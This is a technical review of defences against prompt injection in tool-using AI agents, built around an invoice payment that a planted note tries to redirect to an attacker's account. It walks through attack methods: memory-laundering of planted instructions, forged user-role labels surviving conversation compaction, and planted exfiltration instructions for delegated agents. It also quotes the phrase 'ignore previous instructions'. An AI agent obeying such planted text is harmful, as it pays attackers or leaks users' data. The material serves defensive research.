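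Requests that describe something without naming it need another kind of rule. If a user asks an agent to delete the largest file, every file name comes from the same listing, so provenance cannot show which one is right. Palumbo and colleagues' FORGE independently finds the largest file in the listing and compares it with the agent's choice.

This rule would also have permitted a wrong deletion, because after the agent deleted the right file and read the listing again, another file was the largest. The researchers added a second rule, which blocks the call if any listing the agent has seen points to a different file.

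FORGE had no such rule for hotels. When a user asked for the best-rated hotel below a price limit, an attack that tried to book the most expensive one for the same dates sometimes succeeded.

### Why the model cannot apply the rule itself

Instead of using contracts, a developer could tell the model in the prompt that only certain sources may determine certain parts of an action. The audit by Liao and colleagues tests how far models follow such an instruction.

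For each tool choice and each argument, the audit gives every piece of context one label, based on its source's permission and its content. A piece is valid if its source may settle the decision and its content supports the right answer. It is invalid if its source may not settle the decision and its content offers a competing answer. Almost everything else is neutral, including an unauthorized note that supports the right answer. For Alice's account, the directory entry is valid, the note about A-2 is invalid and the invoice total is neutral. For the amount, the invoice total is valid and the note is neutral.

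In the main experiment, the researchers added one statement to the context and marked its source as trusted in one version and untrusted in the other, keeping the wording, position and task the same. Five open-weight models chose an action in each version. A model's choice differed between versions in 5.4% of cases when the statement competed with the right answer and in 1.7% when it supported the right answer.

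So the models do take the source into account, and this usually helps. When the label on a competing statement changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. But the models did not fully discount untrusted statements. Even with a policy in the prompt on which sources count, they made errors in 9.5% of cases with an untrusted competing statement, compared with 6.7% with no added statement.

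Without the written policy, the average error rate with an untrusted competing statement was 14.9%. The policy's effect varied widely between models. It cut errors from 20.8% to 2.7% for Mistral-Small-3.2, but errors went from 27.2% to 28.1% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a change too small to distinguish from zero. These models are well behind the current frontier, and stronger ones may follow the policy more closely. A gate outside the model applies the same rule whichever model proposes the call.

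Putting the rule in software does not make it objective, because people still have to decide what it should be. The audit's three outside annotators applied its written guide to 2,400 pairs of a decision and a piece of context, and all three chose the same label for 67.1% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.608. Even on the simpler question of whether a piece was invalid, kappa was only 0.626. Two careful people writing a payment contract will probably disagree about some of it too, and it is better for them to find those disagreements before the agent can access the bank account.

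### The contract for Alice's payment

Suppose the company's payment tool takes seven arguments. The gate first confirms that the user asked for a payment, since a correct account number does not show that anyone wanted to pay. It then checks each argument against a contract like this one.

| Argument | Role | What may settle it | What the gate rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payee | Target | The user's request, matched to one directory record | A payee from a document or a memory |
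| Account | Target | The directory's current entry for that payee | A-2 from the note; an account printed on the invoice |
| Amount | Target | The total on the invoice that the request picks out | A figure from any other text |
| Invoice number | Selector | The latest invoice sent from Alice's address in the directory | A newer "invoice" from another sender |
| Payment reference | Content | The invoice, or any other document | Nothing on grounds of source |
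| Urgent-transfer switch | Control | The user or a company setting | An email that calls the payment urgent |
| Bank login | Credential | The surrounding software | Everything else |

The account shows why PACT's defaults need adjusting. They require a target to have at least the user's level of trust, but the directory's answer is internal tool output, which ranks lower. The defaults would therefore block A-1 as well as A-2. Declaring the directory fully trusted would fix this payment, but it would also let directory text fill arguments that need the highest trust in other tools, including credentials.

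A certificate is narrower, because when a lookup procedure confirms that A-1 is the current entry for the payee, the certificate covers only the account argument. The procedure must read the directory's actual response. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) first counted a payee as known if the name had appeared earlier in a structured sender or recipient field, which attackers could poison. The stricter version accepts a value only from the response to a lookup the agent actually made, so text that merely looks like a tool result does not qualify.

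The company's rule also excludes an account number that the user types in, even though the user is trusted enough to set a target. The contract can enforce this by listing the user as a forbidden origin for the account. Another company might reasonably let the user override the directory.

The amount is harder to classify because PACT's default cues for assigning roles do not mention amounts. A program might therefore treat it as content, and the gate would then accept a planted figure of 48,000 euros as well as the real 480. If the program treats the amount as a target, the defaults block the real figure too, because it came from an email.

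The user did let the invoice set the amount, so the contract needs a second certificate. A procedure finds Alice's latest invoice without relying on the agent's choice, much as FORGE finds the largest file, and compares the invoice's total with the proposed amount. PACT limits each certificate to certain roles, but the amount and the account are both targets. The contract must therefore list the invoice procedure under the amount and not under the account, or the procedure could also approve an account number.

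This contract will still pass an inflated invoice that Alice really sent, because the user allowed the invoice to set the amount. Checking that the amount is correct is a separate step.

The payee needs care because a directory can contain two people named Alice. The wrong Alice's account would come from a permitted source, like the legal team's address. If more than one record matches, the gate should stop and have the user choose.

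The contract blocks the note about A-2 as long as the note's recorded origin is still the outside email. If that record is missing, the gate should still reject the note, because PACT assigns low trust to any value of unclear origin in an authority-bearing argument.

Before the contract is enabled, it needs to be tested on legitimate payments as well as on attacks. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into formal rules five times. Every translation agreed with a model judge on all the decisions recorded while it was being built, but on new tasks, three of the five blocked some requests that the hand-written rules handled correctly. The main cause was a rule that required a covered reason, or a fresh confirmation, for every cancellation. The recorded runs contained no cancellation that the airline should have allowed, so the rule could refuse all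 of them and still agree with the judge.

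## Labelling documents and tool results and carrying the labels through a run

A contract can reject an outside account number only if the gate can read a label showing that the number came from outside. That label has to stay attached from the text's arrival to the tool call. The usual method is information-flow control, an older security technique. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the version for agents in three steps: label the data, propagate the labels to whatever the agent derives from it, and check them before each action.

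### Who sets the label

The software that fetches a text has to label it when it enters the run, because that software can identify which tool it called and which server answered. Whoever wrote the text must not set the label, because they could name a false source, as in the forged memory entries that named the agent as their source. The model shouldn't set it either, because the text may already have influenced the model.

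*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes FIDES, which puts a wrapper around each tool to label each field of the returned data separately. An email can therefore have a trusted sender address and an untrusted body. Each label has a confidentiality part, which can list the people allowed to read the data, and an integrity part, which is either trusted or untrusted. Alice's payment depends mainly on the integrity part.

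A person still has to write the labelling rules, and simple rules can mislabel data. Microsoft and GitHub added labels to GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The server marks files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. If an employee pastes text from a web page into a private repository, the agent will receive it as trusted.

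In their tests on AgentDojo, the FIDES researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company labelling its own tools has a harder job because it has no such list of attacks.

Some tools will have no labels. *APPA* (2026) handles their output with a "cast", a registered procedure that gives an unlabelled value a definite label. The developer limits in advance which labels the cast can assign, so that an unreliable classifier can't mark outside text as trusted.

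### What a signature proves about a document

Some documents arrive with evidence of their origin. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists digital signatures, hashes, certificates and metadata among the ways to check a document's authenticity and integrity. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. The issuer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A certificate links that public key to a named person or organisation. Metadata such as an author field is weaker evidence, because someone who can edit the file can usually edit the field too.

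A valid signature therefore shows that someone with the key signed exactly this text. It does not show that the text is correct or safe for an agent to read, because a supplier can sign a false bill and anyone who steals the key can sign anything.

Email has a similar check called DMARC, which lets a mail server test whether a message came from the domain in its sender address. The FIDES paper suggests that a system could use this check to trust sender addresses while still treating message bodies as untrusted. In the payment case, a successful check helps the software find the invoice that came from Alice's address, but it can't confirm that Alice is owed 480 euros or detect someone else using her mailbox.

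A verified signature should therefore add the issuer's name to the label without marking everything in the document as "trusted". The contract for each argument then determines what that issuer may decide.

### How labels combine and spread

When information-flow control combines two inputs, it gives the result the lower of their trust levels, as PACT does, and allows only people who could read both inputs to read it. *APPA* writes both rules as (R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is the level of trust.

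Microsoft illustrates the rule for readers with an example that involves no attacker. An agent is answering Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has written to ask about them. Alex and Priya may read Priya's email, and Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both, so the agent can't send it to Marco without asking.

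The difficulty is the model. In an ordinary program, software can see which variables go into a calculation. A language model reads its whole context at once, and its output doesn't show which parts it used. The cautious rule is to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Applied to Alice's payment, the rule works like this:

1. The user's request enters as trusted, so the context is trusted.
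2. The agent looks up Alice in the directory, an internal source, and gets A-1. The context is still trusted.
3. The agent reads the invoice email. The context is now untrusted.
4. The model writes a payment call with account A-1 and 480 euros. Because it wrote the call after reading the email, both arguments are untrusted.
5. The gate requires a trusted account number and blocks the call.

The payment still fails, even though the account was right and came from the right place. Security researchers call this spread of labels label creep. Under the cautious rule no later step restores trust, so an agent that reads one outside email early in a long run can't pay, send or delete anything for the rest of it. In the FIDES tests, without attacks or policy checks, an ordinary GPT-4o agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, compared with 37.5% with cautious labelling and enforced policies.

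Splitting the work among several agents helps a little, because each agent has its own context. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this without running a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sources of sensitive data, and measured the share of calls that either introduced the sensitive label or ran under it. The share fell when they used more agents and when they assigned the sensitive tools to a few specific agents.

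However, the number of connections to monitor grew, up to quadratically with the number of agents. Labels spread even in the ideal arrangement, where agents communicated directly and only when one step needed another's output. The simulation concerned sensitive data, but low-trust labels spread by the same rule. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

Another option is to make the propagation rule less cautious. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the labels of inputs that the model's output used. Its tool examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. A model can attend to text without using it, so the researchers trained the tool on labelled examples to distinguish the two.

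In a test on 120 tool-call turns from a Qwen3-8B agent under attack in AgentDojo, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with a miss rate of 3.9% per episode for labels that mattered. A policy that blocks consequential calls with untrusted labels stopped all 34 calls that carried out an attack. But Sightline's limit on missed labels is an average, and it assumes that new calls resemble the ones used for calibration, which attackers have every reason to prevent.

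Other systems change how the agent handles untrusted text, or work out sources from a record of the run. In their survey, Wang and colleagues group FIDES, CaMeL, NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry as defences that treat tool safety as an information-flow problem. The four differ in how much they restrict the agent.

### Hiding untrusted text from the model

When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the context, FIDES keeps the context trusted by storing the data in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents.

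Suppose a user wants an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The main model requests the emails and receives variable names instead of their text. It asks a second, quarantined model, which has no tools, to summarize the contents, and gets another variable name back. It then passes that variable to the Slack tool as the message to the colleague. The emails affected the message but not the choice of tool or recipient, so a policy can allow untrusted text in the message and still require a trusted recipient.

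Sometimes the main model has to learn something from the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record that restriction in the label. A policy may then let the answer affect a consequential action, because an attacker who controls the email can influence only one bit. The answer can still be wrong, so the policy should depend on what a false "yes" would cause.

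The researchers tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, without the restricted answers. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies enforced. With the policies switched off, 21 attacks succeeded because nothing prevented the main model from opening a variable and acting on the text. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there were no attacks.

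| AgentDojo setting | No policy checks | Cautious labels, policies enforced | FIDES, policies enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding text recovers part of what cautious labelling loses, except in the travel tasks, where many tools are allowed to run on untrusted input anyway. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES led cautious labelling by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for GPT-4o. Current models might do better.

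One banking task shows how much depends on the original labels. The user asked the agent to change the password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent saw a large amount, which the system had labelled trusted, and changed the password without opening the untrusted description. This broke no policy. But if the transaction list includes incoming payments, anyone could send a payment with an amount chosen to trigger the change.

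### Fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL goes further by having the model write the whole plan before any outside data arrives. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. To get information from an email or document, the program calls a quarantined model that has no tools, much as FIDES does. Each value carries a record of its sources and permitted readers, and a policy checks those records before every tool call.

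For Alice's payment, the program would find the latest invoice, have the quarantined model extract the total, look up Alice in the directory and pay. The invoice could change the total, but it couldn't add a second payment or replace the directory lookup. The program wouldn't read the note about A-2 unless it searched the memory store.

Some tasks can't be planned before the agent sees the data, so planning first makes the agent less flexible. In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira and Iqbal (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but reached only 31.0% utility, and each run took 26.6 seconds on average.

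*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL achieved 37.5% utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies on, about half of what it achieved with them off. The paper's own system, which also enforces policies, achieved roughly double the 37.5%, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. A fixed plan therefore does not have to reduce utility as much as CaMeL's did.

The paper also reports a gap in how CaMeL tracks labels. When a program fails, CaMeL gives the planning model the error message and lets it try again. The message may contain untrusted data, but the new attempt starts with clean labels, as if the model had read nothing. CaMeL censors these messages, which reduces the risk but gives no formal guarantee.

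### Working out the source from the record

NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry mostly leave the agent's design unchanged. They reconstruct where a value came from, so they don't have to treat everything the model writes as untrusted, but the reconstruction can be wrong.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which audits a run after it ends. It builds a graph of the run's tool calls and memory operations, then compares the arguments of each sensitive call with the outside text that could have reached it. It looks first for a unique marker it added when the text arrived, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning, and finally for similarity to individual passages.

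If nothing matches, the outside text may still have changed which tool the agent chose. NeuroTaint then gives another model the history with that text replaced by a neutral placeholder, and asks it to predict whether the agent would still have made the call.

The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, outside text reaches or influences a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of those 200 and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES, which flags any known path from an outside source to a sensitive tool, detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

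The comparison favours NeuroTaint because its designers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow it targets. On InjecAgent, an existing benchmark that labels unsafe actions, the two scored almost the same. An audit added about 0.25 seconds per run and didn't reduce utility, because NeuroTaint doesn't block anything. If the agent pays A-2, NeuroTaint can trace the account to the outside email, but only after the payment has gone through.

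Agent-Sentry, a different system from AgentSentry, checks each action before it happens. It requires the agent to report the source of every argument and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. Agent-Sentry builds a graph of argument sources from these reports. A classifier trained on earlier runs then uses 17 features of the graph and the call, including the share of arguments from untrusted sources and how far values travelled through untrusted retrievals before reaching the call.

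The classifier allows the call, blocks it or leaves it undecided. For undecided calls, the system checks the argument values against a list from earlier legitimate runs, and approves a value only if it is on the list and its source is trusted. A language model judges any remaining calls by comparing them with the user's request.

| How the researchers tested Agent-Sentry | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
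|---|---|---|
| Their own benchmark, trained classifier | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, trained classifier | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, hand-written detectors | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, detectors fitted to the test runs | 95.1% | 94.3% |

The abstract gives the last row, but the two rows above it are better guides to new tasks because they come from held-out runs. Even there, the measure of utility is generous, because it is the share of recorded, already successful runs that Agent-Sentry let through on replay. FIDES's figures also count tasks that the agent itself failed, so the two sets of figures can't be ranked against each other.

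Agent-Sentry's main weakness is that it relies on the model under attack to report where each value came from. The software searches the claimed source for the value and also checks the untrusted text, but Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that this only reduces the reliance on the model. They also say the final judge won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one but has the attacker's account number. In Alice's case, the company's rule that accounts come only from the directory would stop it.

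### What Microsoft's release leaves to the developer

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced on May 20 that FIDES was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. It is an experimental feature of the core Python package from version 1.3.0. The framework propagates labels and checks policies automatically, but a developer still has to:

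- label the data that each tool returns
- mark the tools that must refuse untrusted input
- set the highest confidentiality level that each outgoing tool may handle
- decide whether a violation blocks the call or asks a person for approval
- provide a quarantined model if the agent needs one

The first task is the easiest to get wrong, because the framework treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the mailbox search, Alice's invoice and a thief's email both enter as trusted text, and no later check will catch the mistake. Microsoft is asking developers whether the default should be untrusted.

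The framework hides untrusted text in variables by default. If a developer turns this off, one outside email makes the rest of the run untrusted unless someone explicitly removes the email from the context.

The settings in the announcement apply to whole tools, so a payment tool that accepts the 480 euros from the invoice may also accept A-2. The company could turn on approvals and have a person confirm every invoice payment, but then the labels would save little work. A per-argument contract like PACT's has to be added separately.

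Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes prototypes that come closer by attaching labels to individual arguments in MCP messages and letting a developer write a policy that reads them. To add an MCP server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to define the structure of each tool's results, write a function that carries labels from the tool's arguments to its results, and write or choose a policy for the tool. GitHub's Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, also has experimental support, but only for selected tools from GitHub's own server.

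### Passing labels between agents

When one agent gives part of a task to another, the labels have to travel with the message. Otherwise the receiving agent could mistake the contents of an outside email for the first agent's own findings. In the payment case, an invoice-processing agent might write, "Alice is owed 480 euros, payable to A-2." Both values should still carry the label of the email they came from.

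The second agent also receives some power to act. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) controls the labels and this power together. In its example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the main agent hands the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a planted instruction for the second agent to send the text to an outside web address.

DelegateGuard gives each agent a grant that lists its purpose, the data labels it may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may reach, and how many more times it may delegate. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one. If the user cancels the task, every grant derived from it stops working. The formatting agent's grant doesn't include the outside address, so the software blocks the transfer even if the model tries to make it.

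In 45 attacked workflows with Qwen2.5-7B, confidential data leaked in 38 without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it, and the agents completed all 45 matching legitimate tasks. All 9 leaks occurred in code review, where the agent was allowed to post publicly visible comments. DelegateGuard doesn't inspect what the agent posts.

In a scripted test, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded after the researchers added one outside web address to the grant for convenience. In another test, the prototype accepted a compromised agent's claim that its message carried no labels. The software that owns the data source should set the labels, and the software that delivers messages should carry them forward.

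In scripted workflows, ordinary label checking had the same overall leak rate as DelegateGuard. The grants add protection in cases that labels alone miss, such as when an agent passes on more power than it has or keeps working after the user cancels. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) instead extends CaMeL to several agents.

### The labels on the amount and the account

With per-field labels and hidden variables, Alice's payment can go through. The table follows the values up to the payment call.

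| Step | Value | Label | What the main model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Alice; latest invoice | User, trusted | The text |
| Mailbox search | Sender address | Verified by the mail server | The text |
| Mailbox search | Body of the invoice email | Outside email, untrusted | A variable name |
| Quarantined model reads the body | 480 euros | Outside email, untrusted, number only | A variable name |
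| Directory lookup | A-1 | Directory, internal tool | The text |
| Memory search | Note about A-2 | Outside email, untrusted | A variable name |

The main model has read no untrusted text, so the payment call itself comes from a trusted context. The contract's two certificates allow A-1 as the account and 480 euros as the amount. If the model put the variable from the memory search into the account argument, the gate would find the outside email among that variable's sources and reject the call.

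The result changes if the model opens the invoice variable and reads the email itself. The context becomes untrusted, and so does any account number the model types afterwards, even if it is A-1. To avoid this, the payment software can take the account from the stored directory response instead of using what the model typed.

The memory search is the least secure step. The table assumes the note still has the label of the email it came from three weeks earlier. If the agent saved the note without that label, or a later summary dropped it, the memory tool may return A-2 as the agent's own trusted text. The main model would then see both account numbers, and a gate that relied on the label would have no basis for choosing between them.

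## Keeping the source attached when an agent writes and recalls memories

An agent usually loses the source of a memory when it writes the memory down. In consolidation, a model rewrites what the agent has read into a short entry, which may omit the source or name the wrong one. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, measured how often a model's rewriting loses or misstates the source of outside text. They also built a memory layer that keeps the source in software, where the model cannot rewrite it.

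### How an outside page turns into the user's habit

One of their test runs shows the sequence:

1. During a first task, the agent opened a web page containing a planted "operational continuity note". The note said to resume a workflow called PM-A011 in future related tasks, and that workflow posted a review on Reddit.
2. A model condensed the session into a memory. Its prompt asked for helpful memories and did not mention sources. The entry kept the instruction to resume PM-A011 but left out the page, so it read like one of the user's own workflows.
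3. A later task on the same subject brought the entry back. As *The Price of Safety* (2026) points out, retrieval ranks memories by similarity and never checks trust.
4. The agent followed the entry, and the local test server recorded a posted review.

In the payment case, the outside email could come back as "For Alice, use account A-2", which looks like established practice.

Xu and colleagues counted a memory as laundered if it presented outside content as the user's history, as support for a workflow or as something like a confirmation. They ran 96 attacks built on AgentDojo's banking, Slack, travel and workspace tools, and changed only the model that wrote the memories.

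| Model that wrote the memories | Memories laundered | Attacks that then succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 95.8% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.0% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 12.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.9% | 5.2% |

The store can still hold laundered memories when the rate in the last column is low. Most of these memories caused no unauthorized action in the one later task the researchers tried, but they stayed in the store with a false origin.

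These are small open models, and their prompt did nothing to preserve sources, so the laundering rates are probably near the upper end of what a deployed agent would show.

### Why filters fail after the rewriting

A filter can only check the text, and rewriting removes the wording that filters detect. Xu and colleagues tested several filters on memories written by Qwen2.5-14B and in a local web sandbox, which counted an attack as successful only if the server's state changed. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, then the share of legitimate actions that went through.

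| Defence | Standard cases | Cases with indirect wording | Web sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Block typical injection phrases | 93% / 100% | 93% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Block links, payment terms and similar content | 20% / 50% | 93% / 100% | 30% / 0% |
| Block risky text unless it mentions a user confirmation | 40% / 0% | 3% / 100% | 75% / 100% |

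The phrase filter changed nothing, because the rewriting had removed phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". The other two filters each did well in one setting and badly in another. The samples are small, with 30 attacks and 12 legitimate actions in each of the first two columns, and 20 attacks and 5 legitimate actions in the sandbox.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) tested a language model as a judge, an alternative to these pattern-matching filters. The model scored each memory from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the paper compared a range of cut-offs. At the strictest cut-off that still let every legitimate action through, 25.9% of laundering attacks succeeded. Stopping all of them meant blocking every action.

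Warning an agent about outside instructions helps mainly before it saves them. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) tested a reminder not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation. Agents given the reminder saved fewer malicious instructions, but once an instruction was in memory, the reminder barely changed how often a later session acted on it.

### When the software itself discards the source

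Sometimes the source is lost before the model summarizes the text. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, examined how nine open-source coding agents compact long conversations into summaries. Five of them first flatten the conversation into one string and mark each message with a plain-text label for its speaker. They don't alter such labels when they occur inside a file or web page, so an attacker can write a line there that starts with the label for a user message. After flattening, nothing distinguishes this line from a real user message.

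Dabirsiaghi planted a forged approval telling the agent it did not need to ask before running a command. In the five flattening agents, the summary recorded the approval as the user's own instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. The rate was 0% for the other four agents (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue), which keep each message's role in a separate field. Many of their summaries still mentioned the approval but attributed it to a document.

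The attack depended mostly on the forged label. With the prompt from pi, one of the flattening agents, the approval passed as the user's in 87% of cases with the label and 6% without it. That 6% is far below the laundering rates in the Xu study. Dabirsiaghi used frontier models and the products' real summary prompts, which may explain much of the difference. The low rate suggests that good models with sensible prompts often keep outside text apart from the user's, if the software shows them which is which.

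Once a summary has lost the source, further summarizing does not recover it. Dabirsiaghi compacted the same conversations five times in a row, and with pi's prompt the forged approval appeared as often after the fifth round as after the first. Agents didn't always act on it. In one series, the agent ran the attacker's command in 5 of 5 trials when the conversation was short and in 2 of 5 when it was about 263,000 tokens long. The counts were the same when the user had actually given the approval.

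The agent's software still holds the user's real messages, so it can check the summary against them. Requiring an exact match rejected 72% to 100% of legitimate content, because good summaries paraphrase. A better check tests whether a claim resembles the untrusted text more closely than it resembles anything the user wrote. It caught 77% of the laundered claims and wrongly demoted 2% of the legitimate ones. Keeping the roles in separate fields avoids the problem altogether.

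### How PPMF limits what a memory can authorize

Xu and colleagues built the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall (PPMF), a memory layer that sits between the agent, its memory store and its tools. It stores each memory as a record m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e), where c is the text, s the source, τ the trust level, h the history of rewriting, r the risk labels and e a flag for content derived from outside. A model writes the text, and the platform fills in the other fields from its own event log. The gate reads only the fields the platform fills in, so the words "confirmed by the user" in the text have no effect.

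The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. One rule governs how memories inherit them. For any claim q in a memory:

auth(q) ≤ min { auth(o) : o is a source that supports q }

A claim is the part of a memory that fills a particular argument, such as an account number. It can have no more authority than the least trusted source that supports it. Suppose a model merges a directory entry listing account A-1 and an outside email listing account A-2 into one memory. A-1 keeps the authority of a trusted tool, and A-2 keeps that of an external source. Only an endorsement that the platform records can raise a claim's authority, and each endorsement applies to one user, one target, one kind of risk and a stated scope.

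Before a tool call runs, ordinary code works out which memories support it:

- If the call cites memory identifiers, PPMF uses those memories.
- Otherwise, it puts the call's accounts, files, web addresses and similar arguments into a standard form and matches them against the memory records.
- If several memories match, it keeps them all and applies the lowest trust level among them.
- If the match is partial, unclear or missing, it treats every retrieved memory as support.

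The gate then compares the trust level with the risk of the call.

| Risk of the call | Examples | Lowest trust that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search, inspect a page | External |
| Navigate | Open a saved workflow | User history |
| Change something outside | Send an email, delete a file | Confirmed by the user |
| Purchase | Payment, booking | Confirmed by the user |
| Credential | Change a password | Confirmed by the user |

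PPMF blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action in all three settings in the filter table. Without reliable memory records, the same gate also blocked every attack, but it blocked every legitimate action too because it had no recorded confirmation. PPMF also blocked all 629 attacks derived from real AgentDojo runs, so the true rate at which attacks of this kind get through is below 0.5% with 95% confidence.

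Labels written into the memory's text did not work as a replacement for the gate. In one test, the researchers left out the gate and prompted the writing model to include readable notes on where content came from. Attacks succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 86.7% for ordinary memories.

The legitimate actions in these tests all came with a recorded user confirmation, so 100% success shows that PPMF recognises confirmations, not how much ordinary work it would interrupt. In the example of Alice's payment, suppose the agent takes A-1 from a fresh directory lookup and no memory mentions that account. Every retrieved memory then counts as support, including the note about A-2, and the correct payment would have to wait until the user confirmed it. Even without the note, the published policy requires a confirmation for payments, and the directory ranks below that level.

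### What happens when PPMF's records are missing or wrong

Xu and colleagues also damaged the records on purpose, using 726 cases from AgentDojo runs.

| Fault in the records | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing from 10% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Source missing from 20% | 0% | 81.4% |
| Confirmation missing from 20% | 0% | 78.4% |
| Source changed to user history in 10% | 0% | 100% |
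| Confirmation forged in 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Risk downgraded to read-only in 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

Missing provenance records make the agent less useful but not less secure, because PPMF treats an unknown source as the least trusted. Wrong records are dangerous, and the gate detects nothing unusual in them. PPMF's guarantee does not cover forged confirmations and risk labels.

Changing the source to user history did no harm because high-risk calls need a confirmation whatever the source. For payments, the confirmation record therefore protects the user more than the source record does, and an attacker would gain most by faking a confirmation or persuading the user to give a real one.

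Retrieval can cause the same problem as missing records. With 20 distracting memories in the store and ten memories retrieved per task, PPMF allowed only 79.4% of legitimate actions, because the confirmed memory was often not among the ten. Retrieving 20 memories per task raised the share to 99.0%.

### MemLineage's signatures and what they miss

PPMF relies on the platform to keep its records intact. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) protects the records with cryptography and also records each memory's lineage, the chain of earlier entries it came from. Each entry contains its text, its writer, hashes of the source data and of the context at the time of writing, a trust level, a list of parent entries with a weight for each, and a digital signature over all of this. When the agent recalls an entry, the software drops it if its signature fails verification.

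The entries also go into an append-only log built as a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which changing any old entry changes the top hash. Deleting a memory adds a signed marker to the log and leaves the original in place. Wang and colleagues found few reports of tamper-evident traces among the systems they surveyed.

As with a signed document, signatures and the log don't show whether the content is harmful, a limit that *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes for tamper-evident formats in general. They also don't show where the content came from. When the agent condenses the outside email into the note about A-2, it signs the note with its own key, so the signature is valid even though the content came from outside.

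Ouyang and Hou tested this with three scripted attacks. Signatures and the log alone stopped the first, in which an unregistered writer planted an entry. They didn't stop the other two, in which the entry was planted under the agent's own key or derived by the agent from outside text. The full system, which adds lineage, stopped all three. Because the script fixes both the attacker's moves and the agent's responses, each attack either succeeds or fails, and the blocked attacks show that the mechanism works as designed.

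In another test, with live models, the agent summarized an outside vendor document into memory in one session and recalled only the summary in the next. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex made the forbidden call in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model made it, although with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%. A third model, GPT-5.2, never made the call even without a defence.

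### How distrust travels through the graph

MemLineage uses four trust levels: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted entries, 2 for derived from untrusted ones and 3 for external. A higher number means less trust. The entries form a graph, with an edge from each parent p to the entry c that the agent wrote while p was in its context. The weight w(p, c), between 0 and 1, estimates how much the parent shaped the new entry. With a threshold τ, the rule is:

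trust(c) = max { trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

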